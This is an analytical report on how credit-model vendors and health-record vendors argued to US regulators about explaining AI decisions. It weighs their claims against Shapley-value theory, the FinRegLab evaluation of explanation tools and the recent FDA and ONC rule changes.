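By 2025 Zest was arguing that Shapley's mathematics is "the only defensible way" to explain machine learning models. In its white paper, Zest accuses "legacy industry participants" and a handful of academics of trying to steer lenders towards "so-called" interpretable models. The footnotes cite a talk by Agus Sudjianto, then at the bank Wells Fargo, and Scott Zoldi of FICO.

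Despite the sales language, Zest gives good reasons to doubt that publishing a model's equation makes it understandable. It points out that lenders already use computers to generate reasons for traditional models, and that even a simple credit model has a few dozen features, many of them ratios that are hard to grasp on their own. A large weight on a feature also means little if nearly all applicants have the same value for it.

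Zest's claim that no model explains itself is a weaker answer to the case for inherently interpretable models. When a computer adds up the points on a scorecard, it reports the calculation that produced the score. The lender still has to choose a comparison group, as the two methods in the Regulation B commentary show, and to that extent Zest is right. But anyone with the scorecard can see which group the lender chose and redo the sum. Checking a Shapley explanation of a complex model requires access to the model, specialist software and a decision about how to treat missing facts.

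Zest uses the term "post hoc" in two ways. It argues against interpretable models by saying that practically everyone relies on post-hoc methods. When it defends its own product, however, it contrasts Shapley methods with "problematic 'post hoc' methods" such as LIME. LIME approximates the model, whereas Zest says Shapley methods analyse the model itself. The two do differ technically, but both are post-hoc explanations in the ordinary sense.

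The white paper also describes a new test of Zest's denial reasons. In its example, an invented applicant named Marie has a 58% risk of default, and her main denial reason is recent delinquencies. Zest replaces her delinquency figures with those of approved borrowers and scores her again. Her risk falls to 27% and the delinquency reason drops down the list, so Zest counts the reason as valid. Zest reports that, on a real model, these substitutions improved applicants' scores by an average of 15% to 53%, depending on the reason, and that every reason fell at least five places in the ranking.

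A reason that failed this test would be suspect, but passing is weaker evidence, because swapping almost any poor figure for an approved borrower's figure should improve a score. Zest does not report how reasons chosen by other methods would have done on the same model. Zest's own method also produces the second ranking, so part of the test uses that method to check itself. The procedure closely resembles impute median, which also replaces an applicant's data and rescores her. In 2020 Zest had told the bureau that changing the data in this way moves the analysis from the real world into a hypothetical one.

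The white paper also relies on a 2022 study in which the research organisation FinRegLab and Stanford University tested several companies' explanation tools. Zest took part in the study.

### Access to credit as the price of caution

All three companies claim to help people whom lenders have shut out. Upstart warned the agencies that if fewer banks offered AI-based loans, borrowers would face higher fees, higher interest rates or no affordable credit. In its best figures, from a review of its 2020 lending, Upstart's model approved 26% more borrowers than a traditional model would have, at interest rates 10% lower.

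The bureau had specified the method of comparison, which makes the result more credible than an ordinary marketing figure. But Upstart built the traditional model itself, using logistic regression and standard information from applications and credit files. Upstart's own model used more than 1,000 variables, including data that traditional scores leave out. Because the two models differed in both data and algorithm, a regulator cannot tell from the comparison how much of the gain would remain if a lender used the extra data in an interpretable model.

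In another post, FICO argues that people with thin credit files are hard to score because there is little data about them, and that machine learning "does not create new data". FICO says that in its research on such people, an unconstrained model was slightly more accurate, but the gain disappeared once its researchers added the constraints needed to make scores behave intuitively. The post gives no figures. FICO also concedes that the constraints have a drawback, but it decides which constraints are necessary and benefits if the drawback looks small.

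Zest claims a much larger loss of accuracy. In its 2025 white paper, it asserts that choosing a more interpretable model "almost always means giving up significant accuracy", which leads lenders to approve people who cannot repay or refuse people who could. It reports that lenders switching to its kind of model have in many cases approved 40% more Black and Hispanic borrowers without taking on more risk. This would be a large social benefit, but like Upstart's figure, the 40% compares a new system with whatever the lenders used before, so it is little evidence of how a carefully built interpretable model would have performed. Rudin's view that simple models often do about as well on structured data contradicts Zest's "almost always", and neither FICO's post nor Zest's white paper contains the head-to-head comparison that would settle the disagreement.

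A duty to explain complex models would not necessarily narrow access to credit, even if the models widen it. Upstart told the agencies that it could already produce meaningful reasons in a standard format under the existing rules. If so, the duty had not stopped it from lending. Wider access is an argument against banning complex models or setting a standard of explanation they cannot meet, but a much weaker argument against requiring that the reasons be true.

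Upstart could also cite the government in its support. In 2017 it became the first company to get a no-action letter from the bureau, a document meant to reduce legal uncertainty for new products, and it received another in 2020. In return it had to send regular reports on its model and its fairness tests. In its 2021 letter, Upstart quoted a bureau blog post saying that Upstart's model had expanded credit across every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. The arrangement gave officials far more insight than a comment letter would, but it also meant that the bureau could publish a company's own results and the company could then cite them as coming from a regulator.

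### What banks and consumer advocates asked for

Banks buy these models as well as building their own, and their trade bodies mostly wanted banks to keep their flexibility. The Bank Policy Institute (2021), which represents large US banks, called AI "just another technology" and told the agencies that new regulations were unnecessary. It considered the 2011 guidance flexible enough to cover explainability. Upstart thought the guidance was out of date, but it quoted earlier work by the institute to show that examiners were applying the guidance more strictly to vendors' AI than to conventional systems.

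The Institute of International Finance (2021), a global association of financial firms, was more candid about the technology than any of the vendors. It told the Federal Reserve that there is "no single post-hoc explainability technique that works for all use cases" and that each technique has critical caveats. It said firms should prefer inherently interpretable models, if possible, where explainability is critical. It also reported that some vendors do not share the inner workings of the models they sell to banks.

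These admissions deserve some weight, since many of the institute's members were using the techniques. They also helped the institute's case when it went on to ask regulators not to mandate post-hoc methods, because regulators have a good reason not to impose a technique if none works everywhere. The institute also wanted non-bank lenders to face similar expectations on explainability, which would have raised costs for some of its members' competitors.

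The National Consumer Law Center (2024), a consumer advocacy group with no model to sell, argued to the US Treasury on behalf of its low-income clients that complex models which are not explainable defeat the Act's ban on discrimination. If nobody can tell what a model is using, it is hard to find out whether some harmless-looking variable is standing in for race. Yet a lender can compare approval rates between groups without opening the model, or check whether people from different groups given the same predicted risk default at the same rate. Upstart described both tests and their drawbacks in its 2021 letter. The tests can reveal a disparity but not what caused it, so an unexplainable model makes the law much harder to enforce without defeating it altogether.

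Advocates and vendors have sometimes worked together. In September 2024 the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, a non-profit that campaigns for fair lending, and four technology companies, Zest, Upstart, Stratyfy and FairPlay, wrote jointly to the bureau and the federal housing finance regulator. Their letter, NCRC Innovation Council's *Opportunities for the CFPB and FHFA to Reduce Discrimination in Financial Services* (2024), is mostly about tests for discrimination and barely covers denial reasons. It describes its signatories as a mixture of non-profit advocates and for-profit companies.

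The signatories wanted lenders to search harder for less discriminatory alternatives, which are models that serve the lender's purpose with less harm to protected groups. They asked the bureau to say that a lender using AI for credit decisions might not be doing enough if it tested those decisions with "decades-old" techniques when better ones were available. Zest made a similar request about denial reasons in 2020, when it argued that an older method was inadequate and that the law should push lenders towards a newer one. The letter cites the companies' own figures on loan approvals as evidence that AI can help.

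The coalition's signature shows that the request appealed to people with no software to sell, but it does not verify the companies' figures. The proposal still has merit, because a computer can compare many more versions of a model than an analyst working by hand, and the signers did not ask the bureau to require any particular product.

### What the regulators did

The bureau gave its main answer on denial reasons in a May 2022 circular. As FICO summarises it, every applicant has a right to a specific explanation, and a company must still give one even if it uses an algorithm it may not understand. The bureau also declined Zest's 2020 request and left lenders free to choose their method.

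In a footnote to the circular, the bureau said that post-hoc explanations approximate models and that lenders must still be able to validate the approximations, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. This was closer to the Institute of International Finance's doubts than to Upstart's comments about misplaced perceptions.

Upstart had wanted new sample notices that reflected AI. In September 2023 the bureau instead told lenders that they could not simply tick the closest reason on the existing list if that was not the specific and accurate reason for the refusal. A lender whose model relies on unusual data has to name the factors that led to the refusal, even if they appear on no official form.

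Vendors got more of what they wanted on discrimination testing. The 2024 joint letter quotes a June 2024 bureau report, which said robust testing should include manual or automated searches for less discriminatory models. Zest had been asking for something like this since 2020, and so had civil rights groups, so the report is poor evidence of any one company's influence. The bureau also planned to have its examiners explore open-source tools, which lenders can use without buying anything from Zest.

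Circulars and reports are guidance that the bureau can withdraw. The duty to give applicants the principal reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on either circular.

Both sides of the industry have since used the 2022 circular to support their own approaches. FICO cites it beside a description of its own scores as explainable by design. Zest AI writes that the bureau "rightly criticized" explanations that approximate models, but argues that the criticism does not apply to Shapley methods. Neither company is plainly misreading the circular, because the bureau never named an acceptable method. A lender has to decide which of them to believe, and if it bought its model, much of the evidence will come from the seller.

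## Were the vendors' claims about credit explanations accurate?

Zest told regulators that methods built on the Shapley value always identify the principal reasons for a denial. The formula shows one problem with that claim, and outside tests of vendors' tools show others.

### What the Shapley formula leaves open

A Shapley explanation compares the refused applicant with a baseline, which can be a real applicant, an average or an invented one. For any set S of facts, let v(S) be the change in the risk score when the facts in S switch from the baseline's values to the applicant's and the rest stay as they were. With n facts, fact j gets this share of the difference between the two scores:

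φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of facts that does not include j. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the facts in S come before j, and the second is what j adds once those facts are in place. The formula therefore averages what j adds over every order.

Suppose a lender scores risk as 10 + 20u + 10m + 30um, where u is 1 for high card use and m is 1 for a missed payment. An applicant with both problems scores 70 and a baseline applicant with neither scores 10, so there are 60 points to explain. High card use adds 20 points if it is counted first and 50 if it is counted second, an average of 35. The missed payment adds 10 or 40, an average of 25, so high card use is the principal reason for the higher score.

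Removal methods, such as drop one and impute median, take one fact at a time out of the finished application. Without high card use, the applicant would score 20, a fall of 50 points. Without the missed payment, she would score 30, a fall of 40. The two falls add up to 90 points, more than the 60 to be explained, because each includes the 30 points that the problems produce together. The Shapley average also includes each of these results, as the step in which that fact is added last.

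The same applicant can also be compared with someone who has equally high card use but has never missed a payment. This baseline scores 30, so there are 40 points to explain. Card use is the same for both people, so it gets 0 points and the missed payment gets all 40. Changing the baseline has changed the principal reason, even though the applicant and the model are the same.

Shapley's proof that only one rule meets his conditions therefore applies only after somebody has chosen the baseline, and that choice is a convention. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) makes the same qualification and adds that SHAP software often uses a sample of people as the baseline, so two runs with different samples can explain the same decision differently. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), data in tables rarely have a neutral reference point, and the choice between zero, the mean and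 the median can change the explanation fundamentally.

### How often the baseline changes the main reason

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, used simulated credit files to measure how the choice of comparison group affects the reasons given for a refusal. They trained a complex model, declined the riskiest 20% of applicants, and explained 2,000 of the refusals with a Shapley method. They compared each refused applicant first with a random sample of people who had only just passed, and then with the people who had only just passed whose files the model treated as most similar to the applicant's. Switching between the two groups changed the leading reason for 32% of the refused applicants.

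In their most pronounced case, an applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her card limit. Compared with the random sample, her delinquency accounted for more than the whole gap in risk, and her card use counted very slightly in her favour. The similar applicants who passed all had a delinquency too, but they used only 27% of their limits on average, so compared with them, her card debt became the main reason.

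The researchers had simulated the applicants, so they also knew each one's true risk. Replacing the model's estimates with the true risks changed the leading reason for only about 7% of applicants. In this simulation, the choice of comparison group mattered far more than errors in the model. Zest criticises Sudjianto, among others, for promoting interpretable models, and simulated files may not behave like real ones, but the formula makes the reasons depend on the comparison group, whoever does the calculation.

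The law limits the choice of baseline but does not settle it. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) report that the bureau withdrew its circulars on AI and denial notices in 2025, but that Regulation B and its commentary still require accurate reasons. They examined a Shapley method that Wells Fargo researchers had proposed for denial notices and illustrated with a baseline better than most applicants on every measure. They argue for a baseline close to the approval threshold, because a notice should show an applicant where she fell short of qualifying. That is a sensible reading of the commentary, but both of Sudjianto and Burakov's comparison groups would satisfy it.

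Even with an agreed baseline, a Shapley ranking can leave out a factor whose correction would lower an applicant's risk the most. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card use add 4 units of risk, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 units by itself and recent inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley rule splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting the card-use figure alone would remove all 4 units, and if that figure was a reporting error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking reasons by the effect of changing each one alone can also mislead. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears to matter.

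### An outside test of the vendors' tools

FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, worked with professors at Stanford's business school to test explanation tools on real credit data. They published the study in 2022 and updated it in 2023. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* as the only public, independent evaluation of such tools for US consumer lending that they knew of.

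Seven companies took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The funding came from JPMorgan Chase, the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth and Flourish Ventures, which invests in financial start-ups. A large lender has an interest in regulators accepting complex models. Scott Lundberg, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP, also commented on part of the report. But the report found that some tools did no better than picking facts at random, a result that a sponsor of the industry would be unlikely to want.

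The researchers built four models to predict credit card default, using a national credit bureau's data on about 600,000 people. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 facts about each person. A larger neural network and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, used 652. The researchers picked 3,000 people whom the XGBoost model would have refused and asked for four reasons for each refusal. Five companies supplied reasons, and the researchers added reasons from four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME.

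Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so the team devised two tests of fidelity. In the first, they looked for other applicants who closely matched the refused person on the four named facts. If the model accepted many of them, something other than those facts must have driven the refusal. In the second, they improved the four named facts and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. They also ran both tests on randomly chosen facts as a baseline for the tools.

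| Source of the four reasons | Lookalikes accepted, complex models | Change in predicted default, complex models | Lookalikes accepted, logistic regression | Change in predicted default, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values (4 tools) | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| Random choice | 33% | 0 | 27% | +1 point |

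On the complex models, the four SHAP tools in the table did well on both tests, but LIME was barely better than chance. Making the changes that LIME's reasons suggested slightly raised the predicted risk.

Two other SHAP tools did much worse on the complex models, with 15% and 24% of lookalikes accepted. They ranked facts by the size of the SHAP value and ignored its sign. A large negative value means a fact lowered the applicant's risk, so these tools can list one of her strengths as a reason for refusing her. At least one company in the study was using this approach. A lender therefore can't judge a tool's fidelity just from knowing that it uses SHAP.

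The sign problem may also explain part of LIME's poor results, since two of the three LIME tools ranked facts the same way. Blattner and colleagues suggest that LIME did better on logistic regression because it uses straight lines as local approximations, and logistic regression is already close to a straight line. On logistic regression, LIME beat the SHAP tools on the second test but lost to them on the first.

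### Why two fair tests can disagree

Shanklin and colleagues show that such reversals are not just noise. They prove that two kinds of fidelity test can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One kind keeps only the facts an explanation names and checks whether the model would still reach the same result. The other removes those facts and checks whether the result changes. The FinRegLab tests resemble these two kinds.

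In the earlier example of an applicant with missed payments, a debt in collection and a new account, the choice of test changes which explanation looks best. The drop-one method, which removes one fact at a time, ranked the new account first. But a test that keeps only the named facts favours the missed payments, because 20 of the applicant's 32 extra points remain when they are all that is left on file, compared with 10 for the new account. A vendor that reports only one test of its explanations is therefore also choosing what counts as a good explanation.

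Blattner and colleagues also checked whether the tools agreed. For the same applicant and the same complex model, two of the better SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 of their four reasons. Sorting the facts into 14 broader categories, such as credit use or severe delinquency, raised the average to about 2.3. Much of the remaining disagreement was between facts that tend to vary together, so both tools may have identified the same underlying problem. Still, two applicants with identical files could receive noticeably different notices from two lenders, even if both lenders used a good tool.

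Disagreement between models is harder to interpret, because two models may refuse the same person for different reasons, and accurate explanations of them would then differ. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings across different models trained on credit card data from Taiwan. The strongest and weakest predictors kept stable ranks, but others moved a lot, so the paper advises caution about naming the unstable ones in denial notices.

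The notices also have limits that better software will not remove. On the complex models, improving the four facts named by the best tool brought only 15% of refused applicants under the approval threshold. These models use hundreds of inputs, so no four account for much of the score, and some applicants were far from approval. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a policy summary of the project, suggests that grouping related facts into broader reasons would tell applicants more. It also reports that no tool performed best on all the regulatory tasks studied, which included explaining denials, looking for discrimination and managing model risk.

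### What Zest made of the results

Zest AI cites the study as proof that its approach works, and much of what the company reports is correct. It acknowledges that some uses of Shapley methods failed, and that the researchers did not use real lenders' models or group facts into the reasons that appear on notices. The company is also right that software can compute exact Shapley values for models made of decision trees, although the values are exact only for the baseline the software uses.

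Zest overstates the results when it writes that a Shapley-based approach achieved the best fidelity and that no other approach did better on simple or complex models. This is true of the lookalike test, but on the second test a LIME tool had the top result for the logistic regression, as the figures on the page that Zest cites show.

A reader also cannot tell how Zest's product scored. Blattner and colleagues group the tools by method in their tables of fidelity results for the four models, and they did not set out to name the best and worst products. Zest says it uses "proprietary extensions" of SHAP that preserve the properties that make SHAP valid. If so, its tool was probably among the better ones, but that is an inference from the type of method.

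The study also did not check Zest's 2020 claim that drop one is 11% accurate. Its tests of denial reasons covered SHAP and LIME, but not drop one or impute median.

Zest's own validation experiment replaces an applicant's figures with those of approved borrowers and rescores the applicant. It borrows from FinRegLab's second test but improves on it in one respect, by changing all the figures behind a reason at once, which matches how notices usually group facts.

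But Zest left out the comparison with randomly chosen or closely correlated facts, which is what made FinRegLab's test informative. In the worked example above, replacing either high card use or the missed payment lowers the risk score by at least 40 points, so both would pass as reasons and Zest's test could not show which was the main one.

The fall in ranking is also weak evidence. A Shapley method assigns zero contribution to any feature on which the applicant matches the baseline. If Zest's baseline resembles its approved borrowers, replacing an applicant's figures with those of approved borrowers will lower the rank of almost any reason. Zest also published only averages for eight reasons on a single model, and did not report the number of applicants or how often a reason failed. The experiment cannot support Zest's conclusion that the notices would be accurate.

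### Do interpretable models cost accuracy?

The FinRegLab study appears at first to support Zest AI's claim that interpretable models almost always lose significant accuracy. The logistic regression scored 0.820 and XGBoost 0.871 on AUC, a common measure of accuracy that gives the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter.

However, XGBoost had 652 facts to use, while the logistic regression had 44. The small neural network used the same 44 facts and scored 0.802, slightly worse than the logistic regression, which people can read. The researchers did little to tune either of these simple models, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that much of XGBoost's advantage may have come from the additional facts.

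The companies' own models make the claim look even weaker. One company chose the 20 most important facts and used them to build a model designed to be more interpretable. Blattner and colleagues do not say which of the six company models this was, but all six scored at least 0.844. It therefore beat the logistic regression, which used 44 facts, and came within 0.027 of the best model in the study. The company did not disclose its technique, so it is unclear how interpretable the model was.

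The team behind the scorecard-like entry in FICO's 2018 challenge supported Rudin's opposing view that simple models often do about as well. But Rudin was on that team, so the entry is not independent support for her argument. The challenge was also a small test, with few records and few inputs, and complex models tend to gain most when they have many of both. Sudjianto and Burakov, who used the same data, note that half of its applicants had defaulted, which reflects how FICO assembled the file rather than how any lender's customers behave.

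Recent benchmarks are much broader. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets. One was the explainable boosting machine, which learns a curve for each input and a few more for pairs of inputs, then sums the results. A person can look at every part. It had the highest average AUC, 0.919, while LightGBM and XGBoost, two leading complex methods, each averaged 0.917.

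Its lead came from the 16 artificial datasets. Judging by the published averages, the three methods were within about 0.001 of each other on the 24 real ones. More compact models did worse, and the two that the paper itself proposes trailed the leaders by between 0.006 and 0.014. Whether interpretability reduces accuracy therefore depends on how simple a model has to be. If a regulator asked for a handful of rules, models would probably lose some accuracy, but they might lose almost none if it accepted a few dozen readable curves.

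Interpretable models may also have drawbacks other than lower accuracy, such as longer training times. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets and found that models built to be as sparse as possible took much longer to train. It also describes systematic evaluations of interpretable models as scarce, which makes it easier for both sides to make confident claims.

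"Almost always" overstates these results. Rudin's more cautious "often" fits them better, but the results come from general benchmarks rather than lenders' loan data. None of the vendors has published the comparison that would settle the question. It would give a lender's full set of inputs to a carefully built interpretable model and to a complex one, then compare defaults among the people each would approve.

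### Sorting the claims

| Claim | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley methods can identify facts that drive a complex model's refusals (Zest) | Supported for some versions | Four of six SHAP tools did well on both FinRegLab tests |
| LIME is inaccurate for credit decisions (Zest) | Supported for complex models | Close to random there, but competitive on logistic regression |
| No post-hoc technique works for every use (Institute of International Finance) | Supported | No tool led across FinRegLab's tasks |
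| Shapley methods find the principal reasons "every time" and are the "only defensible way" (Zest) | Overstated | The main reason can change with the baseline, and good tools disagree |
| Doubts about explanation tools are largely "misplaced perceptions" (Upstart) | Overstated | LIME, which Upstart listed as helpful, failed on complex models |
| Interpretable models "almost always" lose significant accuracy (Zest) | Overstated | Near ties on real datasets |
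| Drop one finds the correct reason 11% of the time (Zest) | Untested by outsiders | Zest's own experiment, with no stated standard of correctness |
| Sensible constraints erase machine learning's advantage for people with thin files (FICO) | Untested by outsiders | FICO gave no figures |

FICO's claim is at least plausible. One company in the FinRegLab study submitted an XGBoost model it had constrained so that most inputs could push predicted risk in only one direction, and that model must also have scored at least 0.844. But that result covers card applicants in general and is weak evidence about people with thin files.

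The accuracy of the notices that applicants receive is also untested. The credit bureau hid the names of some facts from the companies, so Blattner and colleagues could not follow how a lender turns a tool's output into a phrase such as "insufficient number of credit references provided". A lender can attach the wrong phrase even when the tool picks the right facts.

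## What have makers of medical AI told regulators about transparency?

US lenders must tell applicants why they were refused, but no comparable federal rule makes a hospital explain the software that helped a doctor choose a treatment. Two federal rules have instead given vendors a financial stake in interpretability in medicine. One exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can review the basis of its advice. The other required sellers of health-record systems to disclose facts about the predictive tools they supply, but the government decided in October 2026 to withdraw it.

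### A way out of device regulation

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. Makers of this exempt software don't need the agency's approval to sell it, whereas device makers may need approval, which takes time and money to get.

Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* sets out the conditions for the exemption. The software must support a healthcare professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease, and it must let her "independently review the basis" for its recommendations so that she does not rely primarily on them. Under the Act, the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a program that looks for tumours on a scan remains a device even if doctors can follow its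 reasoning.

Some tools easily meet the review condition. CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a score for estimating stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat, adds up points for a short list of risk factors. A 76-year-old woman with high blood pressure gets two points for her age, one for her sex and one for her blood pressure. Her doctor can redo the sum and decide whether it leaves out anything important about her. If a neural network estimated the same risk from hundreds of laboratory results, the doctor would have no comparable calculation to redo.

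It is less clear that the network would fail. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. A developer could supply all of this for a neural network without telling the doctor why the network rated a particular patient as high-risk. How much interpretability the exemption requires therefore depends on whether "the basis" of a recommendation means the evidence behind the tool or the reasons for one piece of advice.

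The exemption gives vendors a reason to describe their products as easy to check and to stress that doctors stay in charge. In February 2026 Epic Systems and Oracle Health, two large sellers of health-record systems, answered a government request for views on speeding up the use of AI in clinical care. GRIP's *Epic Systems, Oracle Health submit recommendations for HHS AI guidance* reports that both said clinicians should keep decision-making authority. Many doctors would agree. The position also fits the terms of the exemption and may help a vendor argue that the doctor is ultimately responsible for a mistake.

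### What if the doctor has no time to check?

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software for time-critical decisions as outside the exemption. In 2023 the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the agency to withdraw the guidance, arguing that it added limits Congress had not written into the Act. The argument was legal and did not depend on evidence about how doctors use software. The coalition had a point, since the Act's conditions do not mention urgency. But they do require that the professional be able to review the basis of the advice, and a doctor with only minutes to treat a suspected stroke may not have time to do so.

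In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software, moving the discussion of urgency to the condition on independent review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA's overall approach to time-critical decisions stayed the same, and that the agency still had not said which decisions count as time-critical. According to the National Law Review, the FDA will also consider how far the software automates the decision.

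Other changes helped vendors more. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* reports that the agency chose not to enforce device rules against certain prediction software. In *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), McDermott Will & Schulte expects that month's changes to bring more products to market without FDA review.

The FDA did not ask for public comment before issuing the revision. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for such substantial changes. It also quotes Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, who said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, although the guidance does not specifically mention AI. Anyone can write to the FDA about its guidance at any time, so vendors had a way to make their case. But without a published draft and public comments, outsiders cannot compare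 what vendors asked for with what changed.

### A nutrition label for algorithms

The second rule came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs a certification programme for electronic health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. ONC proposed the rule, known as HTI-1, in April 2023 in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2023). DOTmed quotes Micky Tripathi, who led the office, as telling reporters that an algorithm should have "a standardized nutrition label".

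The finished label had 31 entries, which the rule calls source attributes. From January 2025, sellers of certified record software had to make these entries available to users for each predictive tool they supplied, such as an alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what the entries covered, including who built and paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, its known risks, how its developer validated it and how well it performed. Sellers also had to manage the tools' risks.

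The label would help a hospital decide whether to buy the tool, but nothing on it is an explanation in the sense used for credit denials. A nurse who read the whole label would still not know why the sepsis alert had just gone off for her patient.

The EHR Association, a trade group for sellers of health-record systems, opposed much of the proposal. It had about 30 members at the time, and executives of Altera Digital Health and Oracle Cerner spoke for it in a *Healthcare Innovation* Q&A. In *The Undue Burden of ONC's HTI-1 On Providers, HIT Developers* (Bucciferro, 2023), its chair mainly argued that record systems "serve primarily as alert delivery mechanisms" for tools that other companies or hospitals create, and that vendors using the same supplier's alerts would all have to document the same thing. He did not say that predictive models were impossible to explain or had to stay secret.

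Bucciferro wanted the FDA or its parent department to put the duty on whoever creates the alerts. If the duty stayed with record vendors, he wanted it to cover only alerts that interrupt the user and that the vendor created itself. He also called the end-of-2024 deadline unrealistic. Michael Blackman of Greenway Health, also representing the association, made the same complaint about who creates the tools and called the definition of a predictive tool "overly broad", according to Healthcare IT News' *EHRA takes issue with HTI-1's burdens, competing requirements*.

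Bucciferro's article gives no figures for how many tools come from elsewhere or what the labels would cost. But part of the argument holds without them, because a vendor can't describe the training data of a model that a hospital built for itself. It is reasonable to make the creator responsible.

The FDA was poorly placed to require the labels the association wanted for exempt decision-support software, because Congress had already removed that software from the agency's authority over devices. The association's fallback request would also have excluded a risk score that appears in a column on the doctor's screen, even though such a score can influence a decision without interrupting anyone.

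Record vendors also build their own models. Hundreds of US hospitals used a sepsis model built by Epic. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, yet it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

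### Support from outside the trade association

Mandel, Gottlieb and Mandl (2023) wrote for SMART Health IT, a project at Boston Children's Hospital that develops open standards for health apps. They told the office that transparency was essential, but that it was too early for regulation to specify which facts about data and models must be disclosed. They thought such information was more useful to a hospital choosing a product than to a doctor treating a patient. Their view gave some support to the vendors' complaint about timing, but it was not wholly independent of industry, since Mandel also worked for Microsoft, which sells AI to hospitals.

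Vendors also took part in the process more directly than by sending letters. Hans Buitendijk of Oracle Health sat on the federal task force that reviewed the proposal. ONC's *HTI-1 PR TF 2023 Recommendations Report* (2023) records that he and Sasha TerMaat of Epic presented the trade association's views to the task force in May 2023. They discussed a separate plan to make vendors report data on how customers use their products. Grace Cordovano, who represented patients and their caregivers, spoke to the task force about decision support. The report does not show the vendors using their access to argue against the AI label.

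The office kept the requirement in its final rule, published in January 2024. The association still objected to the amount of work and the short deadline, as Electronic Health Reporter's *Concerns and Uncertainty in the Wake of Sweeping HTI-1 Rule* describes.

### The label comes off

Less than a year after the labels became compulsory, a new administration proposed to abolish them. The proposal, known as HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 requirements and revised seven more. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* said one revision would "fully remove" the labels, which the office now called AI model cards. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, the office argued that nobody had shown that the labels were clinically useful.

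The HTI-5 proposed rule drew more than 6,400 comments. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association (2026) welcomed many of the proposed cuts but wanted to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged. The Medical Group Management Association, which represents medical practices, warned that its members would have to assess vendors' tools themselves and take on inappropriate risk. The California Attorney General (2026) also supported the labels.

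Hospitals and medical practices also have money at stake. A federal label gives every buyer the same information without negotiation, and the seller bears most of the cost of producing it. The buyers' complaint that the change shifts costs to them is credible partly because the office presented developers' savings as a benefit.

In October 2026 the office finalised a smaller package, which removes 14 requirements instead of 34 (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The hospitals got some of what they had asked for, including keeping basic privacy and security requirements. But the office abolished the AI labels and the duty to manage the tools' risks (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The change takes effect at the end of December 2026.

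Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters opposed removing the labels. The office replied that clinicians rarely opened the labels, that the burden discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination.

The first reason is probably true, but some commenters had pointed out that the labels' main readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software, so how often doctors open a label during care is weak evidence of its value to a purchasing committee. The third reason has a bigger problem, which is that many of the tools inside record systems fall outside FDA review, some because of the Cures Act exemption, and the FDA had just loosened its own policy. For those tools, each agency's decision to regulate less makes the other's harder to defend. The office's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings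 covers the whole rule, so it does not show what the labels cost.

The EHR Association (2026) was pleased that the office had adopted "a number of recommendations" that the association and others made before and during the rulemaking. It did not say whether abolishing the labels was one of them. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), acknowledges that suggestions also came through "informal engagements". Vendors plainly benefited from the rule, but the administration was already committed to deregulation, so the rule is weak evidence of vendors' influence.

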